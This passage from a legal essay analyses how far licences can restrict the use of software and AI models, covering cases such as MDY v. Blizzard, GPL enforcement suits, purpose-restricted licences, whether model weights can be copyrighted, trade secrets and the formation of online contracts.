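Two years later, another court limited how far a licensor can take this. A company called MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of *World of Warcraft*. The game's publisher, Blizzard, banned such bots in its terms of use. It argued that players copied the game into their computers' memory each time they played and had permission to do so only if they followed the rules, so players who used bots were infringing its copyright and MDY was liable for helping them. A trial court agreed and gave Blizzard a $6.5 million judgment, but the appeal court reversed it (Entertainment Law Matters, *World of Warcraft Bots Do Not Infringe Video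 Game Developer's Copyright*).

In *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc* (2010), the Ninth Circuit classed the game's ban on bots as a covenant, or contractual promise. The law firm Proskauer quotes the court's test in *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011). A licensee infringes only by exceeding the licence's scope in a way that involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. The broken term must have a "nexus", or connection, with copyright. The bot, Glider, neither copied nor altered the game's software, so its users had broken the contract but had not infringed copyright.

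The judges compared two of Blizzard's other rules. A player who made an unauthorised adaptation of the game would infringe, because adaptation is an exclusive right. A player who harassed others with messages would also break the rules, but would not infringe, because harassment has nothing to do with copyright. Without the second part of the test, the judges reasoned, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by making its licence conditional on good behaviour. They left open a possible exception for licensees who fail to pay, even though payment isn't an exclusive right.

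*Jacobsen* passes the same test, because Katzer modified and distributed the files in ways the licence terms did not allow.

The court still found MDY liable in part under a separate statute on technical locks, and it sent back for trial the claim that MDY had interfered with Blizzard's contracts with its players.

### A program in a weapon

A ban on military use looks more like the ban on bots than like the licence terms Katzer broke. If a company wants to use an image-recognition program for armed drones, and nobody disputes the program's copyright, the company's legal position depends on the wording of the ban and on what it does with the program.

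| What the company does | "You agree not to use the program for military purposes" | "You may copy and modify the program only for civilian purposes" |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the program and copies it onto 500 drones | Breach of contract | Probably infringement |
| Adapts the program to recognise tanks | Breach of contract | Probably infringement |
| Downloads it for crop surveys, then later uses the same copy to aim weapons | Breach of contract | Doubtful |

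The first wording gives full permission to copy and then adds a promise, so the owner has only a contract claim. The second wording never gives permission to copy the program for a drone, and copying is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. In the last row, the company made its copy lawfully, and the only later copying is into the computer's memory. The players who ran Glider also copied only into memory, and that did not give Blizzard a copyright claim.

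The second column is open to argument. A judge who took *MDY* strictly might conclude that an owner's objection to weapons has nothing to do with copyright, and that the wording merely turns disfavoured conduct into infringement. The better answer is probably that owners have always divided up the right to copy. A publisher with permission to print a novel only in hardback infringes if it prints a paperback, and the author's reason for the limit is irrelevant. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, don't have to follow *MDY* in any case.

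Meta's terms for Llama 4 make users promise not to use the model for military purposes, whereas the European clause withholds the licence from people and companies based in the EU. If copyright covers the weights, Meta would therefore find it easier to bring an infringement claim over a European download than over military use.

A licensor can strengthen a covenant by terminating the licence. Once Meta has terminated, the drone company has no permission to copy anything, so each new drone could involve an infringement. But Meta first has to find out about the use. A licence could instead end automatically at the first military use, as GPL version 2 does when someone distributes a program in breach of its terms. A court might regard automatic termination as an attempt to get round *MDY*.

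Copyright conditions do much less for a hosted model, because customers who never copy it don't need a copyright licence to it.

### Licence or sale

The first-sale doctrine and the rule that lets people make the copies needed to run a program protect only people who own their copy, not those who have a licence to use it. Software companies therefore have a strong reason to insist that they license copies rather than sell them.

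In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit largely let software companies use licences to restrict resale. Timothy Vernor sold used copies of Autodesk's design program AutoCAD on eBay. The copies came from an architecture firm that had accepted a licence barring it from transferring them and requiring it to destroy them when it upgraded. Vernor had not agreed to the licence, but the judges held that the firm had never owned its copies, so Vernor did not own them either and infringed Autodesk's copyright by selling them. To decide whether the firm was an owner, they considered whether Autodesk had described the transaction as a licence, significantly restricted transfer and imposed notable restrictions on use.

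Under that test, use restrictions help to prove that there was no sale, whereas under *Lexmark* they have no effect after a sale. Nvidia's restrictions on its driver would therefore help to show that the buyer of a graphics card doesn't own their copy of the driver.

The same court applied *Vernor* to the players in the Blizzard case, according to Copyright Chronicle (2010), a legal blog. It treated them as licensees, although the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman notes in *Teachings from the Blizzard WoW case* (2010) that they never had to return the software, only to destroy their copies if the licence ended.

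Calling a transfer a licence doesn't always make it one, though. In *UMG v. Augusto* (2011), a record company had posted free, unsolicited promotional CDs to critics and broadcasters, with labels forbidding resale. The Ninth Circuit held that the recipients owned the discs because they had not agreed to the terms and the company kept no real control over the discs. In 2005, the Second Circuit in New York had already looked beyond formal title and asked whether a customer had enough of an owner's practical rights.

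The European Union's highest court reached the opposite result from *Vernor* in *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012). UsedSoft traded in second-hand licences for Oracle's database software, which customers downloaded from Oracle's website. The licences were perpetual and, under Oracle's terms, not transferable. The court held that a download combined with a perpetual licence, for a fee that reflected the value of the copy, was a sale whatever Oracle called it. The sale exhausted Oracle's right to control distribution of that copy. The first customer could resell if it made its own copy unusable, and the new owner could download the program from Oracle and run it. A customer whose licence covered more users than it needed could not split the licence and sell the surplus.

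*UsedSoft* probably doesn't help people who pass on a free open-weight model, because they usually keep their own copy and nobody paid for the download. The ruling also rests on a European directive about computer programs, and model weights may not count as a program. The same court refused in 2019 to extend the rule to e-books. Someone who pays for a permanent copy of a specialised model would have a better argument in Europe than in the United States, where the Second Circuit held in 2018 that reselling a digital music file infringes copyright because the transfer makes a new copy.

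### Lawsuits over source code

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US nonprofit that supports free-software projects, has brought several open-source cases. Software companies and individual programmers have brought others. All the cases below involve the GPL.

| Case | Complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conservancy v. Best Buy and others (New York) | Westinghouse put BusyBox, a set of system tools, in televisions without offering source code | Default judgment against Westinghouse in 2010, with $90,000 in damages and an injunction |
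| Artifex v. Hancom (California) | Hancom put the document program Ghostscript in its office software without source code or a paid licence | Confidential settlement after 2017 rulings that mostly favoured Artifex |
| Entr'ouvert v. Orange (Paris) | Orange used the login library Lasso in a government portal without following the GPL | Damages in 2024, including €500,000 for economic loss and €150,000 for moral harm |
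| Conservancy v. Vizio (California) | Vizio sold televisions containing Linux without supplying the source code | Trial listed for late 2026 |
| Hellwig v. VMware (Hamburg) | VMware combined Linux code with its own product without releasing the source code | Dismissed in 2016, appeal lost in 2019 |

The Westinghouse judgment shows that a court will award damages for breach of a free-software licence, but the company had stopped defending itself, so the legal arguments went untested.

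Unlike Jacobsen, Artifex offered its software, Ghostscript, free under the GPL and also sold a commercial licence to companies that wanted to keep their code secret. The court therefore let it seek damages based on the lost licence fee. Hancom argued that it had never signed a contract, but the judge found enough evidence of one to let the claim proceed, partly because Hancom had publicly described its use of Ghostscript as licensed under the GPL. An AI company such as MiniMax, which allows free non-commercial use of a model and sells commercial licences for it, could make a similar argument about lost fees.

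Entr'ouvert, a small French software cooperative, also sold commercial licences. It sued Orange in 2011 and lost at first because the French courts considered the dispute purely contractual. France's highest civil court overturned that in 2022, relying on a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court that owners of software copyright must have the usual remedies for infringement, even against a licensee who broke the terms. The Paris appeal court then found that Orange had infringed. The damages were one of the largest sums awarded in an open-source case, but Entr'ouvert needed about thirteen years to get them.

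### Buyers who sue under someone else's licence

In the Vizio case, the Software Freedom Conservancy is suing as the buyer of a television. It claims that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the programmers who wrote Linux, and that buyers of Vizio's televisions are intended beneficiaries of that contract. If the courts accept this argument, buyers could enforce a licence without owning any copyright.

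The case began in 2021. The court has issued several rulings, but the Conservancy had not reported a verdict by early December 2026. In December 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the case and rejected the argument that federal copyright law displaced the contract claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).

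California law lets a third party enforce a contract if the third party would benefit from it, if providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the contracting parties, and if such enforcement fits the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio disputed only the last condition. It cited guidance in which the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, said that only copyright holders and their assignees can enforce the licence. It also quoted a similar 2012 statement by Bradley Kuhn, the Conservancy's own president. The Conservancy replied that none of this commentary was in the licence and that much of it was published long after it. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2024), the Orange County Superior Court decided that the issue needed a trial.

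In December 2025, the judge issued a tentative ruling that Vizio owed the Conservancy the source code, but the ruling never became final. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), the judge ruled in February 2026 that a jury would have to resolve disputed facts. The jury would also have to consider a simpler claim, that a menu on the television offered the source code and a Conservancy employee accepted the offer. The law firm expects actual harm to be hard to prove because the Conservancy wants code, not money, but the court could order Vizio to hand the code over.

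A victory over Vizio could help people who care about harmful uses of AI, because the developer of an open-weight model may not want to sue a customer. A licence could name the people its restrictions are meant to protect, such as the targets of a surveillance system, and give them the right to enforce those restrictions, but it would need to do so explicitly. In a 2019 case that the Vizio judge cited, California's supreme court refused to let an employee sue her employer's payroll company, even though employees benefit from accurate payroll.

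The Conservancy lost on a narrower question. *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), an Orange County Superior Court ruling, holds that GPL version 2 doesn't require Vizio to let people reinstall modified software on its televisions in a way that keeps the televisions working. The Conservancy replied that it had never asked for this. The judge quoted a sentence in the licence that also matters for use restrictions: "Activities other than copying, distribution and modification are not covered by this License". By design, the GPL doesn't restrict running a program.

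### Two warnings from Germany

German courts have enforced the GPL since 2004, but a later claim failed for lack of proof. Christoph Hellwig, who had written parts of Linux, sued VMware over a product that he believed contained his work. The Hamburg court dismissed the case because Hellwig had not shown precisely which parts he had written and where they appeared in VMware's product. It did not decide whether VMware had combined the code in a way that triggered the GPL. Authorship is hard to prove for Linux because thousands of people have contributed to it. Meta would have less trouble proving who made Llama, though it might struggle to prove that a heavily altered model was derived from Llama.

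Patrick McHardy, who helped write netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic, enforced the GPL successfully for a time, but other developers objected to his methods. He approached dozens of companies over breaches of the licence. Typically, a company signed a promise to comply, with a penalty for any further breach, and McHardy later found another breach and claimed the penalty. Other netfilter developers suspended him from their group in 2016, and many Linux developers publicly promised in 2017 to give companies time to correct mistakes. In 2018 he withdrew a case in Cologne after the appeal judges expressed doubts about it. Under a settlement in 2022, he agreed to enforce his netfilter rights only with the approval of a majority of the project's core team.

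McHardy's demands were hard to resist because they concerned genuine licence terms. A vague list of forbidden uses would give someone like him more grounds for making demands.

### Licences that restrict purpose

These lawsuits were about source code and notices. They could hardly have been about how the software was used, because open-source licences don't restrict use. The Open Source Definition, the standard by which the Open Source Initiative approves licences, rules out any restriction on using a program in a particular "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. The Free Software Foundation likewise insists on the freedom to run a program for any purpose. A licence that bans military use therefore isn't open source under this definition, even if the developer has good reasons for the ban. The argument for the rule is partly practical, since a large program can contain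 hundreds of components and nobody could easily use it if each author added different moral restrictions.

Some programmers have added use restrictions to open-source licences anyway. In 2002 Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data format, took the permissive MIT licence and added the line "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The line appears among the licence's conditions, so it would probably pass the wording test in *Jacobsen*. It would probably fail under *MDY*, because copyright's exclusive rights do not cover whether software is used for good or evil, and a court would find "evil" hard to define. In practice, the ban mainly affected cautious, well-behaved users. The Apache Software Foundation told its projects to stop using code under the licence, and Crockford often said that he had given IBM special permission to use his software for evil. In 2022 his JSON library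 for Java moved to the public domain.

The Hippocratic License, which the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published in 2019, is more serious. It ties the forbidden uses to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and later versions let a developer add specific bans, including one on military activities. This removes some of the vagueness, but it doesn't connect a forbidden use to copyright when a user merely runs the program, so in the Ninth Circuit the program's author might still have to rely on contract.

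Courts have enforced one kind of purpose restriction, the ban on commercial use. In 2006 an Amsterdam court ruled against a gossip magazine that had printed family photos the broadcaster Adam Curry had posted online under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. It awarded no damages but set a penalty of €1,000 for each photo the magazine printed again in breach of the licence. In 2010 a Belgian court awarded a band €4,500 after a theatre festival used its song, also under a non-commercial licence, in an advertisement. These restrictions worked partly because the forbidden uses involved copying and publishing the work. American courts have been less receptive. Great Minds, a publisher that licensed its school materials for non-commercial use, sued FedEx for charging schools to photocopy them. It lost in 2018 because the schools' own use was non-commercial and they could pay someone else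 to make the copies.

The closest software case concerns Neo4j, a database company that had offered its main product under the AGPL, a relative of the GPL. In May 2018 it added the Commons Clause to the licence, which barred non-paying users from reselling the software or selling certain support services, according to an order by the Northern District of California (2021). John Mark Suhy, who ran the consulting company PureThink, and others removed the clause and offered a version of the software called ONgDB as free and open-source software.

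The defendants argued that the licence itself let them remove the added restriction, because Neo4j had kept the full text of the AGPL, which allows a recipient to remove any "further restriction" attached to the software. The court ruled that this text binds licensees but not the copyright owner, who may license its work on any terms it likes. The Open Source Initiative, in *User beware*, called the result unexpected because the AGPL was meant to let users remove such additions.

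Neo4j won mainly on other grounds. The court stopped Suhy and the others from advertising ONgDB as a free and open-source version of Neo4j's product, because that was false. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2022, though the software lawyer Mitchell (2022) points out that its ruling is not a precedent. After a trial in 2024, the district court also held Suhy liable for removing copyright information and awarded Neo4j $597,000. Neo4j thus defended a commercial restriction and recovered a substantial sum by challenging the false advertising and the altered licence files. It did not establish that commercial use alone would have infringed its copyright.

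Suhy appealed, and the Free Software Foundation (2025) filed a brief disputing Neo4j's account of the AGPL. The Software Freedom Conservancy also filed a brief, arguing that Neo4j had chosen to adopt the whole AGPL and that the court should not relieve it of the consequences. The outcome of the appeal is unconfirmed. An AI developer can avoid the problem by writing its restrictions into its own licence, as Meta does, instead of adding them to a standard licence that may give users the right to remove them.

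## Whether model weights can be owned

A copyright licence can restrict people who never agreed to it only if somebody owns a copyright in what they copy. US law probably gives AI developers no copyright in their model weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives the fullest argument for this view. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley teaches law at Stanford.

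### Numbers that nobody chose

Copyright in the United States protects original works by human authors. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, often billions of numbers, to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. Engineers choose the examples and the training method, but they don't choose the value of each weight.

Henderson and Lemley compare model weights with pictures and text made by AI. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), copyright requires a person to have had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. The Office likens a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style gets roughly that, but the machine determines the rhymes and the words. Henderson and Lemley think developers have no more control over their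 weights than this user has over the poem, and perhaps less. They mention researchers who wanted models that expressed particular political views. Developers typically make such a model by collecting texts that express the view and training the model until its output tends to agree with them. This influences what the model writes, but the training process sets the weights.

Henderson and Lemley's other objection is that weights are functional. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation", however it is written down. In their view, weights are in effect a procedure for turning input into output.

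The objection that weights are functional is weaker on its own, because computer programs are also functional and Congress chose to protect them. The Copyright Act defines a program as a set of instructions that a computer uses to bring about a certain result, and Henderson and Lemley themselves describe weights as "instructions that convert inputs into outputs". They also acknowledge that most of the cases against protection involved rivals who copied one functional element, such as an interface, and wrote the rest themselves, whereas a person who downloads Llama copies the whole file. A developer's copyright claim therefore seems more likely to fail because weights lack a human author than because they are functional.

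### Photographs and compiled programs

The developer's best reply is that many authors use machines to create their work. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, the costume and the lighting, even though the camera produced the image. An AI developer's staff likewise decide which texts to use and in what proportions, define what counts as a good answer, write sample conversations, and discard versions they dislike. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers can sometimes edit a particular behaviour precisely, but point out that training produces most of a model's behaviour automatically.

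Such choices could amount to authorship of something, but copyright protects only choices that a work expresses. Anyone can see Wilde's pose in the photograph, but a decision to add more computer code to the training data changes numbers throughout the file. The developer probably made that decision because the model then did better on tests, which is a functional reason. A company that gave its model an odd personality through thousands of dialogues written by its own staff would have a better claim than one that tuned its model for mathematics, but it would still struggle to identify which numbers express the personality.

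A developer could also describe training as a kind of compiling. A compiler translates source code into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes. No human picks those digits, just as no human picks a model's weights, yet a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copyright protects object code.

Henderson and Lemley answer that object code derives from text a programmer wrote by hand, while weights do not clearly reflect anybody's authorship. A compiler also preserves the programmer's instructions and their order, whereas training has a random element, so two runs on the same data can produce quite different weights. If the training data is the model's "source code", people other than the developer wrote most of it.

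### Still no ruling on weights

As of early December 2026, neither a US court nor the Copyright Office appears to have decided whether a developer owns a copyright in its weights. The closest precedent is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an image generator called the Creativity Machine and applied to register the copyright in one of its pictures. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine" and named the machine as its only author.

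The Office refused, and the federal appeal court in Washington agreed. Judge Patricia Millett's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) held that an author has to be human. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment. That left the ruling standing but did not make it binding nationwide.

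Under *Thaler*, a developer cannot claim copyright in model weights by naming its training program as the author. A sensible developer would instead claim to be the author itself because it built and used the program. Thaler made a similar argument about his machine, but the appeal court refused to consider it because he had given it up earlier in the case.

A lawsuit in Colorado deals more directly with human steering. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and he said he entered at least 624 prompts. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture when he would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim. It has asked the court to uphold that refusal, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Developers would cite a victory for Allen.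 A loss would weaken their position, since he could look at each image and decide what to change, and developers do not choose weights that way.

Some lawyers who write licences already assume that weights have no copyright. Michael Dolan, who runs legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, told TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that a weights file is "basically data". In May 2026 the foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence that grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights, so users need not work out which of them exist. This is easy to do in a permissive licence, because a developer loses nothing by granting a right it may not have, but a developer that wants to restrict users must actually hold the right.

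Meta has claimed copyright in model weights, but no court examined the claim. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies, including one to the code-sharing site GitHub in March. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a site that promptly removes material after such a notice avoids liability for it, so the site has little reason to ask whether the sender's copyright is valid. The person who posted the material can object, and the site can then restore it unless the sender sues. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices.

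A developer that wanted to know whether copyright protects its weights could apply to register them with the US Copyright Office, which it would normally have to do anyway before suing over a US work. If the office refused, any user of the model could cite the refusal against the developer.

### The training data and the code

A developer probably could not claim copyright in the weights as a collection of its training data. US copyright protects a collection only if somebody selected or arranged the contents with a little creativity, and the Supreme Court held in 1991 that an ordinary telephone directory did not qualify. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking everything available on the internet is a creative selection. Even if the dataset qualified, the weights would have to be substantially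 similar to it, which they rarely are.

Developers also have a strong reason not to argue that their weights are a database of training texts. The argument would help the authors and publishers who are suing them on the theory that models contain copies of their works. When the *New York Times* showed that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, OpenAI told the court that this was "highly anomalous".

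Two European courts ruled in November 2025 on whether AI models contain copies of the works they were trained on. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an "infringing copy" without proof that it had stored a copy. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that song lyrics were "reproducibly included in the models" because prompts could make the models output them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). The rulings can be partly reconciled, because the Munich court had evidence of memorised lyrics and the London court had no such evidence about images, though The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes them as directly contradictory. The London case was on appeal in February 2026.

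If the Munich court is right, a developer could in theory own something inside its weights. It could write a long poem and train the model to recite it, so that anyone who copied the weights would also copy the poem. Henderson and Lemley consider a version of this trick and call it technically dubious. They also think developers are unlikely to try it, because it would concede what the developers' opponents are trying to prove.

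Developers have a more ordinary claim to the software that they release with a model. This software is the part of the release most likely to be protected by copyright, but Henderson and Lemley call it a thin layer that users can easily replace. Many other programs can load the same weights, so someone who runs Llama with one of them needs only the weights from Meta. A developer could store its weights in a format that only its own program reads, but other programmers would probably work out the format and write compatible software. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), which excused Google's copying of a programming interface as fair use, would help them.

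### Europe and Britain

The result is much the same under European copyright law, which protects a work only if it is its author's own intellectual creation. *Licences for local AI models* (2025), by the Austrian law firm Schoenherr, finds little such creation in a model, because the training program sets the parameters. People choose the number of artificial neurons and the arrangement of the layers, but technical requirements may leave them too little creative freedom for copyright to apply.

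The European Union also has a database right, which requires investment but no creativity. Somebody who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it for fifteen years. Model weights probably do not qualify, even though training a large model is expensive. The EU directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. In a 2004 case about horse-racing data, the EU's highest court also ruled that money spent on collecting existing data counts as investment but money spent on creating data does not, and training creates the weights. The right also belongs only to makers with sufficient ties to Europe, so Mistral could try to claim it more easily than Meta's American parent company.

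A developer has a stronger claim to copyright in Britain, at least on paper. The 1988 copyright statute gives some works with no human author fifty years of protection, and it counts whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. In 2006 the High Court applied this rule to the images in an arcade game and held that the author was the programmer, not the player. A company that organises a training run fits the statute's description of an author well.

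The work must still be original. British courts now look for an author's free and creative choices, which a work without a human author can hardly contain. The government may also abolish the provision, an option it included in a consultation opened in December 2024. Even a successful claim would cover only what people do with the weights in the United Kingdom.

### A cartoon filter in Beijing

Chinese courts have protected model weights without treating them as copyrighted works. On 15 June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched a filter that turned users' faces into cartoon characters as they filmed themselves. ByteDance's Douyin company had trained the model behind the filter on characters that artists drew by hand to match real faces. Seven weeks later a rival photo app, B612, introduced a filter with very similar results. Douyin sued B612's operator, Yiruike, for more than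 5 million yuan.

Experts compared the two models and found that their structures and the data in their convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, were very similar. The cartoons also had similar flaws. Yiruike said that an outside firm had developed its filter independently, but it could not produce adequate training records. The trial court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan and another 100,000 for its costs, according to the Office of the Beijing Law-Based Governance Commission's *科技法治典型案例集*, an official collection of technology cases.

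The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025. According to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court relied on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause about business ethics, rather than copyright. Douyin had paid for the drawings and the training, and Yiruike had used the result to compete for the same users. That September, China's Supreme People's Court listed the ruling among the model cases it publishes to make lower courts more consistent, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

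A copyright claim might have had some chance in China, where courts give more weight to a person's direction of AI output than the US Copyright Office does. The Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025) describes a case in which the court gave a man copyright in a portrait he had generated with Stable Diffusion, because his choice of prompts and settings and his later adjustments reflected his own taste. A developer could make a similar argument about its training choices, though it would be harder to call them a matter of taste.

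Unfair-competition law helps a developer mainly against rivals. Yiruike competed for Douyin's users, but a drone maker that breaks a ban on military use may not compete with the model's developer. The commentary in the Beijing collection also warns judges that this law is not a "master key" and that they should accept similarities that come from public technology or lawful improvements.

Another case in the collection more closely resembles the situation of an open-weight developer. A data company had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech and released 200 hours under an open licence. A competitor offered those 200 hours for download on its own site, allegedly to attract members, and argued that it had respected the licence's rules on attribution and non-commercial use. The court found no copyright in the recordings as a collection, because their selection and arrangement were not original.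 It found no trade secret either, since the company had published them. But it treated compliance with the open licence as an important measure of business ethics and ordered the competitor to pay 102,300 yuan. By the same reasoning, an open-weight developer might be able to sue a rival in China for ignoring its licence, even if the developer owns no copyright in the model. US law has no close equivalent, because its tort of misappropriation is narrow and copyright law often displaces it.

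### Secret weights

Developers that keep their weights secret have much stronger protection. In the United States, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because other people do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The information doesn't need to have an author or be original. The weights of a hosted model on well-guarded servers should qualify easily, so the provider could sue an employee who stole them or a rival that knowingly bought the stolen file. Schoenherr points out that secrecy alone already gives such a provider an effective monopoly over its model.

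Publishing the weights ends their trade-secret protection, because anyone can then obtain them. A licence cannot make them secret again. The developer can still keep unreleased training data and methods secret, though trade-secret law allows people to study a published model and work out what they can.

Meta had given LLaMA only to approved researchers before it leaked, so somebody who downloaded the file early, knowing where it came from, might have been liable for taking a trade secret. That argument gets weaker as the file spreads. In 2004 a California appeal court threw out an injunction against a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs, because so many other people had posted it by then that it had probably ceased to be secret. A developer whose weights leak therefore has very little time to get them taken down, and the quickest tool, the takedown notice, requires a copyright.

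### A copyright licence without a copyright

Henderson and Lemley (2024) write in the preprint of their article that a traditional open-source licence becomes "relatively meaningless" without a copyright behind it. Permissive licences are affected least because they already let users do almost anything, though a developer might no longer be able to require users to keep its name on the model.

The loss is much greater for a restrictive licence. The difference between a condition and a covenant disappears, because breaking a condition can't be an infringement if there is no copyright to infringe. Meta's refusal to license some Llama 4 models to Europeans would then have no more force than its military clause. Meta could still terminate a drone company's licence, but the company wouldn't need a licence to keep copying the weights, and only a promise to delete them could oblige it to stop. Meta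 also couldn't claim statutory damages, and it could owe damages itself if it sent takedown notices knowing that it had no copyright.

Many businesses will obey the licence whether or not the weights can be owned. Cooley advises companies to check that a model's licence permits their planned use before deploying it, and few want to pay for the lawsuit that settles the question. Someone building a weapon in private is less likely to be so careful, and Meta would then have to show that they had agreed to a contract.

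## Contract terms and their limits

A developer can sue a customer who breaks a promise even if nobody owns the model's weights or its output. Under California law, the developer has to prove that a contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the customer broke a term and that the breach caused damage. The customer can also argue that federal copyright or antitrust law prevents a court from enforcing the term.

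AI developers have hardly tested these terms in court. In their 2025 article, Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended accounts, but found none that had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its terms. Most of the relevant law therefore comes from disputes over other things, such as phone listings, song lyrics and social media posts.

### Whether there is a contract

A business can't escape an agreement it signed by saying that nobody read it. Online terms are harder to enforce, because a court has to decide whether the user had fair notice of them and did something that showed agreement. The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of online agreement.

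| Kind of agreement | What the user does | Do courts enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scrollwrap | Scrolls through all the terms, then clicks to accept | Usually |
| Clickwrap | Clicks a button or ticks a box that says "I agree" | Routinely |
| Sign-in wrap | Clicks to continue, near a notice that links to the terms | Sometimes |
| Browsewrap | Simply uses the site | Rarely, unless the user knew the terms |

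Two of three judges found that Katherine Chabolla had not agreed to the terms of ClassPass, which sells access to gyms, when she bought a trial subscription. She had sued over renewal charges, and ClassPass argued that she had agreed to settle disputes by arbitration. Three sign-up screens mentioned the terms in small grey type with blue links. The majority found the notice on the first screen too inconspicuous, and found that she had done nothing on the other two that clearly signalled assent. One of those two screens had the sentence "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use and Privacy Policy" above a button labelled "Continue". The dissenting judge thought she had agreed on all three screens.

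The same court rejected another company's sign-in terms seven weeks later, in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, although Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* notes that one judge urged it to reconsider its approach. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025) contrasts these rulings with a Fourth Circuit decision that enforced a streaming service's sign-in terms. Results vary even within California, and Goldman's *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026) discusses a later case there in which a trial judge viewed ClassPass's terms more favorably.

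AI developers can easily avoid this uncertainty by making people click "I agree". According to Henderson and Lemley, Anthropic requires this of anyone who opens a Claude account, and Meta requires it for official downloads of Llama. ChatGPT used a sign-in wrap, and people could use one version without logging in. Henderson and Lemley also found Stable Diffusion, an image model, on a third-party site that showed no terms at all.

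Terms that a company only posts on its site can bind someone who knows about them. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, the social media company X sued a business that scraped public posts and sold the data. Bright Data said it had closed its X account and no longer had a contract. Judge William Alsup found that it still had one, because it was a sophisticated company that knew the terms and kept using the site. A rival AI laboratory would similarly struggle to claim that it didn't know about OpenAI's ban on training competing models.

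The terms also have to cover what the defendant did. Meta lost a separate case against Bright Data in January 2024 because its terms governed "use" of Facebook and Instagram, and the court decided that scraping public pages while logged out did not count as use. Rub points out in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* that a company can fix such a problem by redrafting its terms.

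### Promises that look like copyright

Redrafting a contract helps less against preemption, the rule that federal law can displace state-law claims, including contract claims. Section 301(a) of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are "equivalent" to a copyright owner's exclusive rights and concern the kind of material that copyright covers. This is called express preemption because the statute states it explicitly.

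For the purposes of section 301(a), copyright "covers" more material than it protects. Copyright does not protect a bare list of facts, for example, but most courts still apply section 301(a) to a claim over copying one. Otherwise a company could use state law to restrict material that Congress deliberately left free. Copyright law may therefore block the contracts AI developers use to control their weights and outputs, even if it does not protect the weights and outputs themselves. One federal appeals court did hold in 2004 that ideas fall outside section 301(a). That ruling could help a developer whose weights count as a mere method, but Henderson and Lemley consider it plainly wrong.

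Courts usually decide whether a claim is equivalent to copyright by asking whether it requires proof of an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying. Suppose an accountant copies a client's files. A claim based only on the copying has no extra element, but a claim that he breached a duty of confidence does, because he could breach that duty without copying anything, for example by reading the files aloud to a competitor. In a contract case, the difficult question is whether the promise itself is a sufficient extra element.

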